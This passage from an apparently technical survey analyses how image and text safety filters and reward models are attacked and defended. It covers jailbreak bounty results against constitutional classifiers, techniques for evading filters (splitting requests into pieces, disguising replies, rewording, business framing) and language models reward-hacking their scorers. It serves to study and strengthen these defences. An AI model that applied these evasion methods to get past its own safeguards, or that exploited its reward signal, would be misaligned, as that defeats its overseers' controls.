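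The training that made the filter harder to evade also made its gradient more useful for producing images, as expected if the same spurious slopes cause both problems. Croce and colleagues found that even ordinary CLIP could produce interpretable pictures when they averaged over 32 randomly altered views of the image, much like Shen and colleagues' remedy, though the robust encoder's pictures were still better. They did not test the robust encoder as a guide for a diffusion model, and list that as future work.

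### Defences against an opponent who knows about them

A defence can look strong only because the attack used to test it was designed for a different system. Attacks that take the defence into account are a more informative test, and three recent defences for image generators differ a lot in how thoroughly they were tested this way.

Das, Duddu and colleagues (2024), in *Espresso*, start from a weakness of filters that only measure closeness to a banned concept, which is that any direction away from the concept lowers the score. Their filter also compares the image with an acceptable counterpart, such as "peaceful" for "violence". With $c_u$ the banned phrase, $c_a$ the acceptable one and $\tau=0.01$, the probability that the image is unacceptable is

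$$\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x),\psi(c_u))/\tau}}{e^{\cos(\phi(x),\psi(c_u))/\tau}+e^{\cos(\phi(x),\psi(c_a))/\tau}}.$$

If the two cosines are 0.25 and 0.23, the probability is 88%, so a small difference is decisive. Fine-tuning pushes the embeddings of banned and acceptable prompts further apart.

Das and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the defence and has white-box access to a copy of the whole system, and they adapted existing attacks to this setting. The table gives the percentage of unacceptable images that Espresso and MultiHeaded missed with ordinary prompts and under the most successful of five attacks.

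| Concept | MultiHeaded, ordinary | Espresso, ordinary | MultiHeaded, attacked | Espresso, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 39 | 14 | 95 | 40 |
| Violence | 90 | 20 | 91 | 38 |
| Disturbing | 89 | 53 | 100 | 70 |
| Hateful | 100 | 42 | 100 | 37 |

Espresso is clearly better, though it raises false alarms on 1% to 8% of acceptable images, compared with about 1% for MultiHeaded. It still misses over a third of the images in every category under the worst attack. For hateful images, the attacks worked no better than ordinary prompts, perhaps because they produced more blatant images, which are easier to recognise. Das and colleagues mostly used one generic formula to adapt the attacks to all the defences, so an attack built specifically for Espresso might do better.

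*SC-Pro*, by Park, Hwang and colleagues (2025), works with an existing filter. When a prompt evades the filter, a slightly different input often produces an image that the filter catches. The system therefore generates 16 images from slightly varied versions of the prompt's embedding and blocks the request unless enough of them pass. If each image from an evading prompt had an independent 50% chance of passing and the system required at least 13 passes, the prompt would succeed only about 1% of the time.

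On Stable Diffusion with its own filter, this defence cut the pass rate for one set of adversarial prompts from 67.3% to 18.7%, but it also cut the pass rate for harmless prompts from 98.7% to 88.7%. Generating 16 images is slow, so Park and colleagues offer a version that checks images from a fast one-step generator, which reduces the time from 65 seconds to 2.5. However, on a set of human-written prompts, the fast version with the same filter let through 54.8%, compared with 48.7% with no added defence. The one-step images may differ too much from the ones the user receives.

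When the attacker designed prompts to survive the variations, the share that got past SC-Pro rose from 18.3% to 59.8%. Park and colleagues write that the method "still performs effectively", and the same prompts got past the unprotected filter 93.1% of the time. Finding 200 such prompts also took seven days of computing on one graphics card. Even so, most of the original benefit is gone, because an ordinary attack succeeds only 67.3% of the time with no defence.

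In a test on image editing, the informed attack got through 1.6% of the time, compared with 24.6% for the ordinary one. This is weak evidence for the defence, because the search had failed to find good attacks. The informed attack got past even the unprotected filter only 6.6% of the time.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, check the image while the generator is still making it. A small classifier reads the diffusion model's noise estimate $\epsilon_\theta$ at an early step and stops generation if the estimate looks like the start of an unsafe image. They reason that a disguised prompt and a plain one must lead to similar images, so their noise estimates should be similar too. The classifier was right on 91.0% of a test set with ordinary unsafe prompts and 93.9% of one with adversarial prompts. Half of each set was harmless, so guessing would get 50%.

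The seven competing filters averaged between 53% and 65%, but that comparison exaggerates the new method's advantage. All seven read only the prompt, and some did badly largely because their thresholds were unsuitable. When every filter is set to catch 95% of the ordinary unsafe prompts, the new method blocks 26.1% of harmless prompts and OpenAI's moderation service blocks 44.5%. The harmless prompts in both training and testing were photograph captions from a single dataset, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise that dataset.

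Yang and colleagues made their adversarial prompts with five existing attack methods, which were not designed to change the noise estimate. The 93.9% therefore doesn't show how the detector would perform against an attacker who knew about it. SC-Pro's figures give some idea of how much difference that knowledge can make.

### What white-box results mean for a hosted service

The white-box results apply almost directly to filters that anyone can download, such as the LAION detector and Stable Diffusion's filter. Someone who wants to get an unsafe image past the LAION detector and into a training dataset can alter the image's pixels before posting it online.

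Users of a hosted image generator control only the prompt, so the 0% results don't mean that users will always get past the filter. Das and colleagues argue that a filter that withstands a hypothetical, stronger attacker will also withstand real users. That argument works only if the hypothetical attacker can do everything a real user can, and an attacker limited to tiny pixel changes can't do that.

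Keeping a filter secret helps less if it uses a public encoder. Attackers who knew only the encoder cut the LAION detector's accuracy on unsafe images from 99.6% to 28.2%.

Ordinary mistakes may matter more for such a service. Nobody had optimised Park and colleagues' human-written prompts against the filters, but 48.7% of the resulting images passed Stable Diffusion's filter and 50.8% passed MultiHeaded. These rates include any images that were harmless or too poor in quality to judge, so the true miss rates are probably lower.

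## How do text safety filters hold up under adversarial testing?

Most tests of text filters use human testers rather than gradient-based attacks. The testers spend hours or weeks looking for wording that a filter misjudges, and researchers record how long or how many attempts it takes to find a failure. Filters seem to have improved a lot by these measures since 2022, but serious failures are now so rare in testing that it is hard to say by how much.

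### A filter for injuries in stories

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) uses a task that non-experts can judge. A language model adds one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and a filter has to block any continuation in which a character is injured. The task represents situations where a single failure would be a catastrophe.

Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier on about 166,000 labelled passages, then put it through three rounds of adversarial training, retraining it after each round with the new failures included. In the first round, contractors wrote passages that described injuries but that the classifier rated as safe. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those passages to produce more. In the third, contractors rewrote passages using a software tool that highlighted the words with the largest gradients and ranked replacements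 by how much each lowered the score.

The table gives the average time a contractor needed to find a failure.

| Filter | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the work needed to fool the filter, but a contractor could still do it in under an hour. On ordinary data, the filter missed 2 of 2,447 injurious passages both before and after the training, so a test on that data alone would not have shown the improvement.

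The low miss rate depends on a very strict threshold. The filter blocked any passage it scored as more than about 0.2% likely to contain an injury, so it rejected about a quarter of harmless passages. This matters little in story writing, because the generator can try another sentence, and raters liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. In a chatbot, though, a false alarm means refusing someone's question. The times in the table may also understate how hard the strict filter is to fool, because the contractors' tool accepted a passage once its score fell below 5%.

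The failures also seemed to become milder, with injuries implied rather than described. That finding relies on one researcher's blind ratings of ten passages per filter. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they still found passages with direct injuries, so the contractors may just have searched in the wrong places.

### Filters trained from written rules

Judging whether an answer would help someone make a chemical weapon takes more expertise than spotting an injury in a story. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, therefore used a language model to produce the training data. They wrote a "constitution", a list of rules describing permitted and forbidden content. The rules permit explaining the properties of household chemicals, for example, but forbid content about acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote questions and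 answers for each category, and the researchers added translations, paraphrases and versions in the style of known jailbreaks. A developer can cover a new kind of harm by changing the rules and generating new data.

One classifier checks the prompt and another checks the reply. The reply appears on the user's screen as the model writes it, so its classifier estimates after each token (a word or part of a word) whether the complete reply will be harmful. Once the estimate crosses the threshold, the system stops the reply for good, so what counts is the highest estimate so far. If $z_t$ is the classifier's raw output at token $t$, training uses the prediction

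$$p_T=(1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_T)+\omega\max_{t\le T}\sigma(z_t),$$

where $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. At $\omega=0$, every token contributes to learning, which keeps the early stages stable. At $\omega=1$, the prediction matches how the filter works in use.

Sharma and colleagues mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that get detailed answers to the great majority of questions in a field. They reason that a complicated project needs many correct answers. If a technique has an independent 60% chance of getting each of ten answers, it gets all ten only 0.6% of the time.

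Participants could earn up to $15,000 for getting a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total and submitting 113 reports. None of the reports showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for anyone to deploy it. Finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours is also statistically compatible with a true rate of about one every 1,600 hours.

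Many of the best reports exploited the automatic grader instead of the filter. The grader compared each answer with a checklist of details, and testers scored points by turning the question into a more innocent one or by getting very long answers that happened to include many items on the list. The grader was also a learned scorer, and the prize money gave testers a reason to optimise against it.

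Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. With these filters, the model refused over 95% of automatically generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, but this increase was not statistically significant. It was small partly because the filters covered only one subject. A version trained with the same methods on the prototype's broader rules had a false alarm rate of about 1.74%.

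In a public test soon afterward, determined participants got past the filters despite the 95% figure. According to Anthropic's web page about the same work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants could check each answer with an automatic grader, which a real attacker could not do. The filters also stayed the same all week, whereas a company could update them after the first success.

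### Judging the reply together with the prompt

In further testing, Anthropic's researchers found two types of attack that got past filters that check prompts and replies separately. One spreads a harmful request over pieces that look harmless individually, and the other disguises the reply so that it may make sense only to someone who has seen the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied two such attacks to difficult science questions to measure how much they reduced the model's usefulness. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. By the formula given earlier, the jailbreak taxes are 56% and 34%. This large difference suggests that an attacker who keeps looking could find an attack with a lower tax.

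The remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and uses it to keep rating the reply as it is generated. Cunningham and colleagues tested it with human testers. They counted a technique as a serious failure if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries (0.019 per thousand) with the separate filters and 2 in 226,000 (0.009 per thousand) with the exchange classifier.

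This halves the failure rate, but the counts are too small to establish a difference. If the two systems were equally weak, the exchange classifier would account for two or fewer of the fifteen failures about a quarter of the time. The exchange classifier also used a larger network to check replies than the old system did, so any real improvement may have come partly from the network's size rather than from seeing the prompt.

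### A cheap probe and a stronger classifier

The exchange classifier took 50% more computation to run than the separate filters. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues had a small classifier check every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger classifier. A false alarm from the small classifier then uses some extra computation instead of causing a refusal, so its threshold can be low.

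The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which is much cheaper because it reuses the activations that the protected model computes anyway while writing its reply. If $a_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, the probe computes

$$z_t=v\cdot a_t+b,$$

with learned weights $v$ and a learned constant $b$. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, roughly 20,000 times fewer than running a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

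Training the probe is awkward because each label describes a whole exchange. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless sentences and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% rating for the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by averaging the outputs over 16 tokens, which gives $\bar z_t$, and weighting the loss at each position by

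$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{s}e^{\bar z_s}}.$$

A position with $\bar z_t=3$ gets about 400 times the weight of one with $\bar z_t=-3$. The probe can therefore rate the opening of an exchange as harmless with almost no penalty, even when the exchange later turns harmful. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight and a large penalty, which is appropriate because a single alarm is enough to stop a reply.

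The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, and the system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two outputs. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, this combination caught more than either the probe or the classifier alone. The probe's ratings also correlated less with the external classifier's ratings than two external classifiers' ratings correlated with each other.

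Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, adds that probes are harder to fool because attackers can't easily manipulate a model's internal activations. The recorded attempts don't test that claim, because the attackers weren't targeting the probe. In earlier work, Dathathri and colleagues steered text by following the gradient of a small classifier on hidden states, which soon produced nonsense. A chatbot user can't follow such a gradient directly, because they can only change the activations through words.

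The table compares the four systems. The intervals are computed from the counts as if failures were independent random events, which probably makes them too narrow.

| System | Serious failures | Test queries | Failures per 1,000 queries | 95% interval | Relative cost | Traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 | 150% | 0.038% |
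| Small and large classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

All four intervals overlap. The three systems that read the prompt and reply together had 8 failures in 993,000 queries combined. If these systems were no better than the separate filters, a result this good would occur a little under 5% of the time. They are probably better, although the protected models differed and some questions and prizes changed between tests. The fall in cost is far larger and much more certain.

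The final system flagged 0.05% of a month's real traffic, including any harmful requests it was right to block. In its summary, Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original filters, but the baseline is the 2025 paper's 0.38-point rise in refusals, which was measured in a different set-up and was not statistically significant. In the table, the final system flags about a third less traffic than the separate filters and somewhat more than the two intermediate systems.

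Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that gets all eight answers in at least half the detail. They had found four such jailbreaks against the separate filters, but used 3.5 times as many queries. If the final system were equally weak, they would still have had about a one-in-three chance of finding none.

Testers in the prize programme also found no universal jailbreak for the system with a small and a large classifier, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found one, with substantial effort and automated tools. Zhu and colleagues' automated search got nearly all of 25 harmful requests past Anthropic's filters. Both results suggest that the prize programme underestimates what a well-equipped attacker can do.

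### Wider safety margins in 2026

Newer filters cover more subjects and are deliberately set to block more. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, with filters covering subjects including cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic reports that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others tested these safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch and found no universal jailbreak.

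Researchers at Amazon then reported a way to get past the cybersecurity safeguards. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the model until 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. A retrained filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but wrongly flags more ordinary programming requests. The 99% figure is weak evidence of how well the filter would block new techniques, since Anthropic trained it to stop this one.

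In the same announcement, Anthropic explains why it made the filters block many requests that are probably harmless. In the notation used earlier, Anthropic lowers the threshold $\tau$, so an evader has to push the harm score $h(x)$ further down. A small evasion may then unlock only the probably harmless requests in this safety margin. At launch, Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The biology filter was very broad at first, and Anthropic later rewrote its rules to allow more harmless uses.

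In its report on the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak and that false alarms are rarer than with Fable 5 at launch. These reports don't give failures per thousand queries, so they don't show whether the new filters are harder to evade than the four in the table.

### Open guard models on new prompts

Open guard models are easier for outside researchers to test because anyone can download them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The most accurate, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

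Over a third of the public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones, so the two sets are not directly comparable. The published totals imply that, among harmful prompts alone, Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the public ones and 29% to 36% of the new ones, so the different mix explains very little of the fall.

Young suspects that some models saw the public prompts in training but can't prove it. The new prompts were also harder because many presented a harmful request as ordinary business or research. The models did worst on the business prompts, getting 96.8% of them wrong. Whether such a request is harmful can depend on who is asking, although the people who labelled the prompts agreed closely with one another. Young wrote the new prompts for the study, using styles of attack that seemed likely to work, so the 33.8% figure does not estimate performance on typical new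 attacks.

Young recommends judging guard models by how little they lose on new prompts, but a small loss can just mean that a model was poor to begin with. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest loss, falling from 56.2% on public prompts to 49.7% on new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, a larger model in the same family, fell from 84.8% to 46.9%. Given a margin of error of about eight points, the two did about equally well on the new prompts, so the larger model lost more because it did far better on the public ones.

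Young also tried seven versions of the guard models' instructions. Qwen3Guard's overall accuracy varied by only one percentage point, which Young takes as a sign that it understands harm rather than matching patterns. Its collapse on the new prompts makes that hard to believe. Two other models answered the prompt as a chatbot would, instead of giving a verdict, in 11% to 14% of cases.

### The same reply in different words

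A guard model can also change its verdict when a reply is reworded but its meaning stays the same. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, describe one that rated a simple refusal to answer as 98% likely to be safe and another refusal as 41% likely. To test six open guard models, they had a language model paraphrase a set of replies and discard any paraphrases whose meaning had changed.

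Of the replies that a guard had confidently rated unsafe, 36% to 75% had at least one paraphrase that changed the verdict, depending on the guard. Of those confidently rated safe, the share was always under 1%. This asymmetry would help an evader, who could reword a blocked reply until one version passes. This method needs no gradient and works much like best-of-n selection.

However, the rates for unsafe replies include exactly 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that very few replies fell into this group. Some of the original verdicts may have been wrong, in which case the paraphrase corrected them. The measure counts a reply if any of its paraphrases changes the verdict, so it rises with the number of paraphrases.

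To make the guards more consistent, Pinneri and Louizos trained them to give all $n$ versions of a reply the same score. If $p_i$ is the probability that version $i$ is safe and $\hat p$ is a shared target, the loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|p_i-\hat p|.$$

A guard could reduce this loss to zero by giving every text the same score, so the choice of target matters. When the target was the average score, the guards drifted toward labeling everything safe, and their accuracy on a separate benchmark fell slightly. Pinneri and Louizos instead choose the target based on how the scores are distributed. If a few versions score much safer than the rest, they use the 25th percentile so that those few don't pull the target up.

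With this rule, the rate of changed verdicts for confidently unsafe replies fell from around half to 10% for the larger guards and 7% for the smaller ones, and average accuracy rose slightly. The benefit carried over only partly to unfamiliar styles such as legal language and pirate talk. In these styles, the larger Llama Guard's rate fell from 58% to 37% for unsafe replies but rose from 6% to 10% for safe ones. The larger Granite Guardian showed the same pattern, so the training made false alarms more likely in these styles.

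### How much of this involves gradients?

The attacks on image filters used the filter's gradient to search for failures automatically, but none of these text experiments did. Ziegler and colleagues' tool comes closest, though it used only the size of the gradient, to show which words mattered. The tool cut the time to find a failure by 35% to 41%. Its ranked list of replacement words may have helped more than the gradient did, and producing that list requires only the filter's scores.

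An implied injury, a harmful request in business language and a reworded reply are all texts that a person might write. These failures are more like CLIP's mislabelling of realistic photographs than like the fooling images that an off-manifold gradient would produce. Wording is unrelated to harm, as $x_2$ was unrelated to quality in the two-input example. But wording varies a great deal in real text, so a lack of variation in the training data can't explain a filter's sensitivity to it.

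Passages that fooled Ziegler and colleagues' final filter fooled the earlier versions nearly as often. The failures could still come from slopes left over from random starting weights. All the versions started from the same pretrained network and shared most of their training data, so they could have the same leftover slopes.

The evidence suggests that text safety filters are generally vulnerable to attackers who search for inputs that fool them. Nobody got through the public demo for the first five days, and experts with automated tools succeeded where participants in the prize programme had failed. Longer or better searches find more failures, just as drawing more candidates in best-of-n selection makes it more likely that the scorer badly overrates one of them.

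A more direct test of the gradient explanation would be to run a white-box search against an open guard model and check whether the results read like normal text and whether they also fool a separately trained guard. If most failures are ordinary text whose meaning the filter fails to capture, making its gradient better behaved will do little to prevent them.

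## What makes a scorer harder to exploit?

Errors specific to one scorer are the easiest to deal with, because other scorers trained for the same job will usually score the affected outputs differently. Dandapanthula and Boffi's damping and Shen and colleagues' random augmentation change how a sampler uses a scorer. Most of the remedies below instead change the scorer itself or combine several scorers.

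### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

An ensemble is a group of scorers that rate the same output. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the ratings $r_1,\dots,r_k$. One is the mean, $\bar r$. The other two are pessimistic, which means that they lower the score when the scorers disagree:

$$\min_i r_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar r-\kappa\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k(r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

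The second subtracts a multiple $\kappa$ of the variance from the mean. Suppose five scorers rate a bad reply 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 7.0, and all five rate a good reply 2.5. The bad reply has the higher mean, 3.0 to 2.5. But it scores lower than the good reply on the minimum, 1.9 to 2.5, and on the mean minus half the variance, 1.0 to 2.5.

Pessimism helps only where the scorers' errors differ. In the two-input example, the minimum of $x_1+3x_2$ and $x_1-3x_2$ is $x_1-3|x_2|$, so leaving the data manifold in either direction lowers the score. But if the second scorer is $x_1+2x_2$, the minimum still increases with $x_2$, and 80% of the gain from a gradient step is spurious.

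Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a gold scorer of 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five much smaller scorers. The five learned from the same comparisons and differed only in their random seeds. In one version, the researchers made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among human raters.

With best-of-n selection, ensembles raised the final gold rating over single scorers by up to about 30% when labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. The gold rating never fell as $n$ grew under either pessimistic score, even at $n=12{,}500$, but it did under the mean score when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic scores reduced the fall in gold rating but didn't prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented the fall without notably lowering performance. A single scorer needed a weight of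 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using comparisons made by people. They trained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then turned each into five scorers to compare ensembles whose members share a pretrained network with ensembles whose members don't.

On a summarisation task, summaries chosen by best-of-n with a single scorer beat the original model's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. Those chosen by an ensemble of scorers built from the same pretrained network won 87.3%, and those chosen by an ensemble built from different pretrained networks won 90%. A larger scorer trained on the same comparisons decided the winners, so all three figures may be too high.

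Reinforcement learning still exploited weaknesses that every member of the ensemble shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot for helpfulness, the share of replies containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the comparison data. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. All the members scored these changes as improvements, so the problem could not be detected by looking for disagreement among them.

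Coste and colleagues' ensembles did better, although one would expect them to do worse because they all shared a pretrained network. The researchers' measure of quality may explain part of the difference, since a gold scorer that also overrates lists would count lists as improvements.

Taking the minimum of several scorers' ratings also requires the ratings to share a scale. Training on comparisons uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding any constant to all of a scorer's ratings for a prompt doesn't change its loss. A scorer whose ratings are two points below the others' would then nearly always supply the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two ratings in each comparison toward zero.

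In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that as the number $n$ of independently trained scorers grows, the true quality achieved by optimising their mean approaches that achieved by optimising the average scorer that the training procedure produces. The difference shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. If that average scorer is correct, the ensemble approaches the ideal result, but averaging does not remove any bias the scorers share.

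A developer can't use the theorem to decide how many scorers to train, because its bound contains a constant that can be as large as $e^{2R/\beta}/\beta$, where $R$ is the largest possible rating and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. For ratings between −1 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the constant can reach about 5 billion.

Ensembles also take more computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaces three scorers with one network that has three output layers, and reports similar gold ratings. But the three outputs share almost the whole network, so they probably share more errors than separate scorers would.

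*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between two scorers had a correlation of −0.70 with the gold rating on replies written to exploit one of them, but only −0.05 on ordinary replies. Penalising every disagreement therefore adds noise to training. For image generators, *GARDO* (2025) applies the KL penalty only to images whose rating is suspiciously high compared with an ensemble's. In its experiments, penalising about 10% of the images was enough to prevent exploitation, and the penalty did not hold back improvement on the rest.

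### Conservative training for design problems

Someone designing a robot or a protein often has measurements of past designs but no quick way to test new ones. A common method is to train a scorer on the measurements and follow its gradient to a design with a high predicted value. In *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) train the scorer to give low ratings to the designs such a search would reach.

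During training, they start from measured designs and take 50 gradient steps uphill on the current scorer $f$. If $D$ is the set of measured designs, $y$ their measured values and $\mu$ the distribution of the endpoints, the loss is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big]+\gamma\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\mu[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_D[f(x)]\big).$$

The first term fits the measurements. The second lowers the scorer's ratings of the endpoints and raises its ratings of the measured designs so that ratings don't fall everywhere. The final search also takes 50 steps, which keeps it in the region that training covered. Under several assumptions about the network, Trabucco and colleagues prove that with a large enough $\gamma$ the scorer doesn't overrate the endpoints on average.

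The two-input example shows why this works. For a linear scorer $ax_1+bx_2$ and steps of size $\eta$, every endpoint lies $50\eta\,(a,b)$ from its starting point. The second term is then $50\eta\gamma\,(a^2+b^2)$, which is a charge for steepness. Let $c=50\eta\gamma$. If each update treats the endpoints as fixed, training settles at

$$a=\frac{1}{1+c},\qquad b=0.$$

With $c=0.1$, the useful slope drops only from 1 to 0.91. The useless slope shrinks about 1,000 times as fast as it would from fitting the measurements alone, because $x_2$ barely varies in the data. With $c=1$, the useful slope drops to 0.5. If $\gamma$ is very large, moving away from the existing designs barely improves the score.

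Trabucco and colleagues compared methods on seven design tasks by the highest true value among 128 proposed designs. The rescaled average was 0.985 for conservative training and 0.750 for plain gradient ascent. Ensembles fell between them, at 0.829 when using the minimum of their predictions and 0.852 when using the mean. On the task of choosing a body shape for a simulated "ant" robot, plain ascent reached 0.293 and the ensemble minimum 0.479, both below the 0.565 of a design already in the data.

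Conservative training's advantage came from the tasks with continuous inputs. On the three protein and DNA tasks, it did about as well as plain ascent or slightly worse. In three of the seven tasks, a learned model also supplied the "true" value, so a design could have received falsely high scores from both models.

Training a generator cautiously, by keeping it close to its starting point, can backfire. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that language models trained more conservatively on fixed data can exploit a scorer more when they are later trained on their own replies.

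### Retraining on high-scoring bad answers

Text has no small steps for a gradient search to take, so Bukharin and colleagues train a language model to find the overrated replies. Let $r_1$ be the scorer they want to improve and $r_2$ another scorer. Whenever $r_1$ rates a reply above the average ordinary one, the searching model earns

$$r_1-m\,r_2,$$

with $m$ between 8 and 12, and otherwise it earns much less. The most rewarding replies are therefore ones that $r_1$ rates above average and $r_2$ rates very badly.

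The researchers keep the replies with unusually large disagreement and pair each with a good ordinary reply, which they label as better. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the training data and retrain $r_1$ from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeds.

They also ran the search against three leading preference scorers with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human judges agreed that the reply the scorer rated higher was the worse one in 100%, 83% and 79% of the pairs they checked. Some of these replies had no punctuation, and others contained gibberish in the middle of a long text. Larger scorers were harder to exploit in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but these results show that size alone doesn't remove such basic errors.

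Language models trained against the improved scorers kept getting better for two to three times as many steps as those trained against ordinary scorers. In a test with a gold scorer, the best quality they reached was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was delayed exploitation. The improved scorers were 84.0% accurate on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, compared with 83.3% for ordinary training. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

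The method depends on $r_2$ being right. The search can't find a bad reply that both scorers rate highly. No one checks the labels either, so if $r_2$ underrates a good reply, that reply can enter the training data as a bad example. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the replies were too similar.

Adversarial training appears to make scorers harder to exploit, but the evidence does not point to a permanent fix. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), language models drifted less from their starting point when the scorer used to train them had been adversarially trained, and a language model judge preferred their replies. Stronger adversarial training gave no significant improvement over a medium amount.

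*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a scorer retrained to correct the exploits found in an earlier run. It was about as accurate as the old scorer on test comparisons. When a language model trained against the new scorer, results on a separate benchmark again rose and then fell while the scorer's rating kept climbing. This is compatible with the delay that Bukharin and colleagues measured, but it suggests that a generator with enough training will find exploits that the last search missed.

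In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) leave the scorer unchanged and train an "auditor" to recognise exploitation from the scorer's internal activations. An auditor trained on one kind of task also helped suppress exploits on others. But the auditor is also a learned scorer, so a generator trained to satisfy it might learn to fool it too.

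*HARVE* (2026) edits a scorer without retraining it. Such a scorer computes its rating as $w\cdot a$, where $a$ is a list of activations and $w$ a list of learned weights. The method compares good replies with matched exploits to find directions in the activations that exploits have in common, then removes the part of $w$ along those directions:

$$w'=w-Qw,$$

where $Q$ is the projection onto them. If $x_2$ were known to be the bad direction in the two-input example, this would turn the weights $(1,3)$ into $(1,0)$. The edit improved robustness across eight scorers and preserved their general ability. It requires examples of the exploit, though, so a new kind of exploit may survive it.

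### Certified robustness from random noise

Failing to find an input that fools a scorer doesn't prove that none exists. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives a guarantee that covers every change up to a certain size. The method makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each colour value, and takes the classifier's most common answer.

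To derive the guarantee for a filter with two answers, suppose it labels a share $p$ of the noisy copies "unsafe", with $p$ above one half. An attacker who changes the image by $\delta$ shifts every noisy copy by $\delta$. The number of verdicts that change depends on the shape of the filter's boundary, which is unknown. The worst case is a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$.

Along the direction of $\delta$, the cloud is a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. A flat boundary with a share $p$ of the cloud on its unsafe side must lie a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the centre, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The attacker's shift brings the centre closer to the boundary by $\|\delta\|$, so the share still called unsafe is

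$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

This stays above one half, and the verdict stays the same, as long as

$$\|\delta\|<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius is possible if $p$ is all one knows about the filter.

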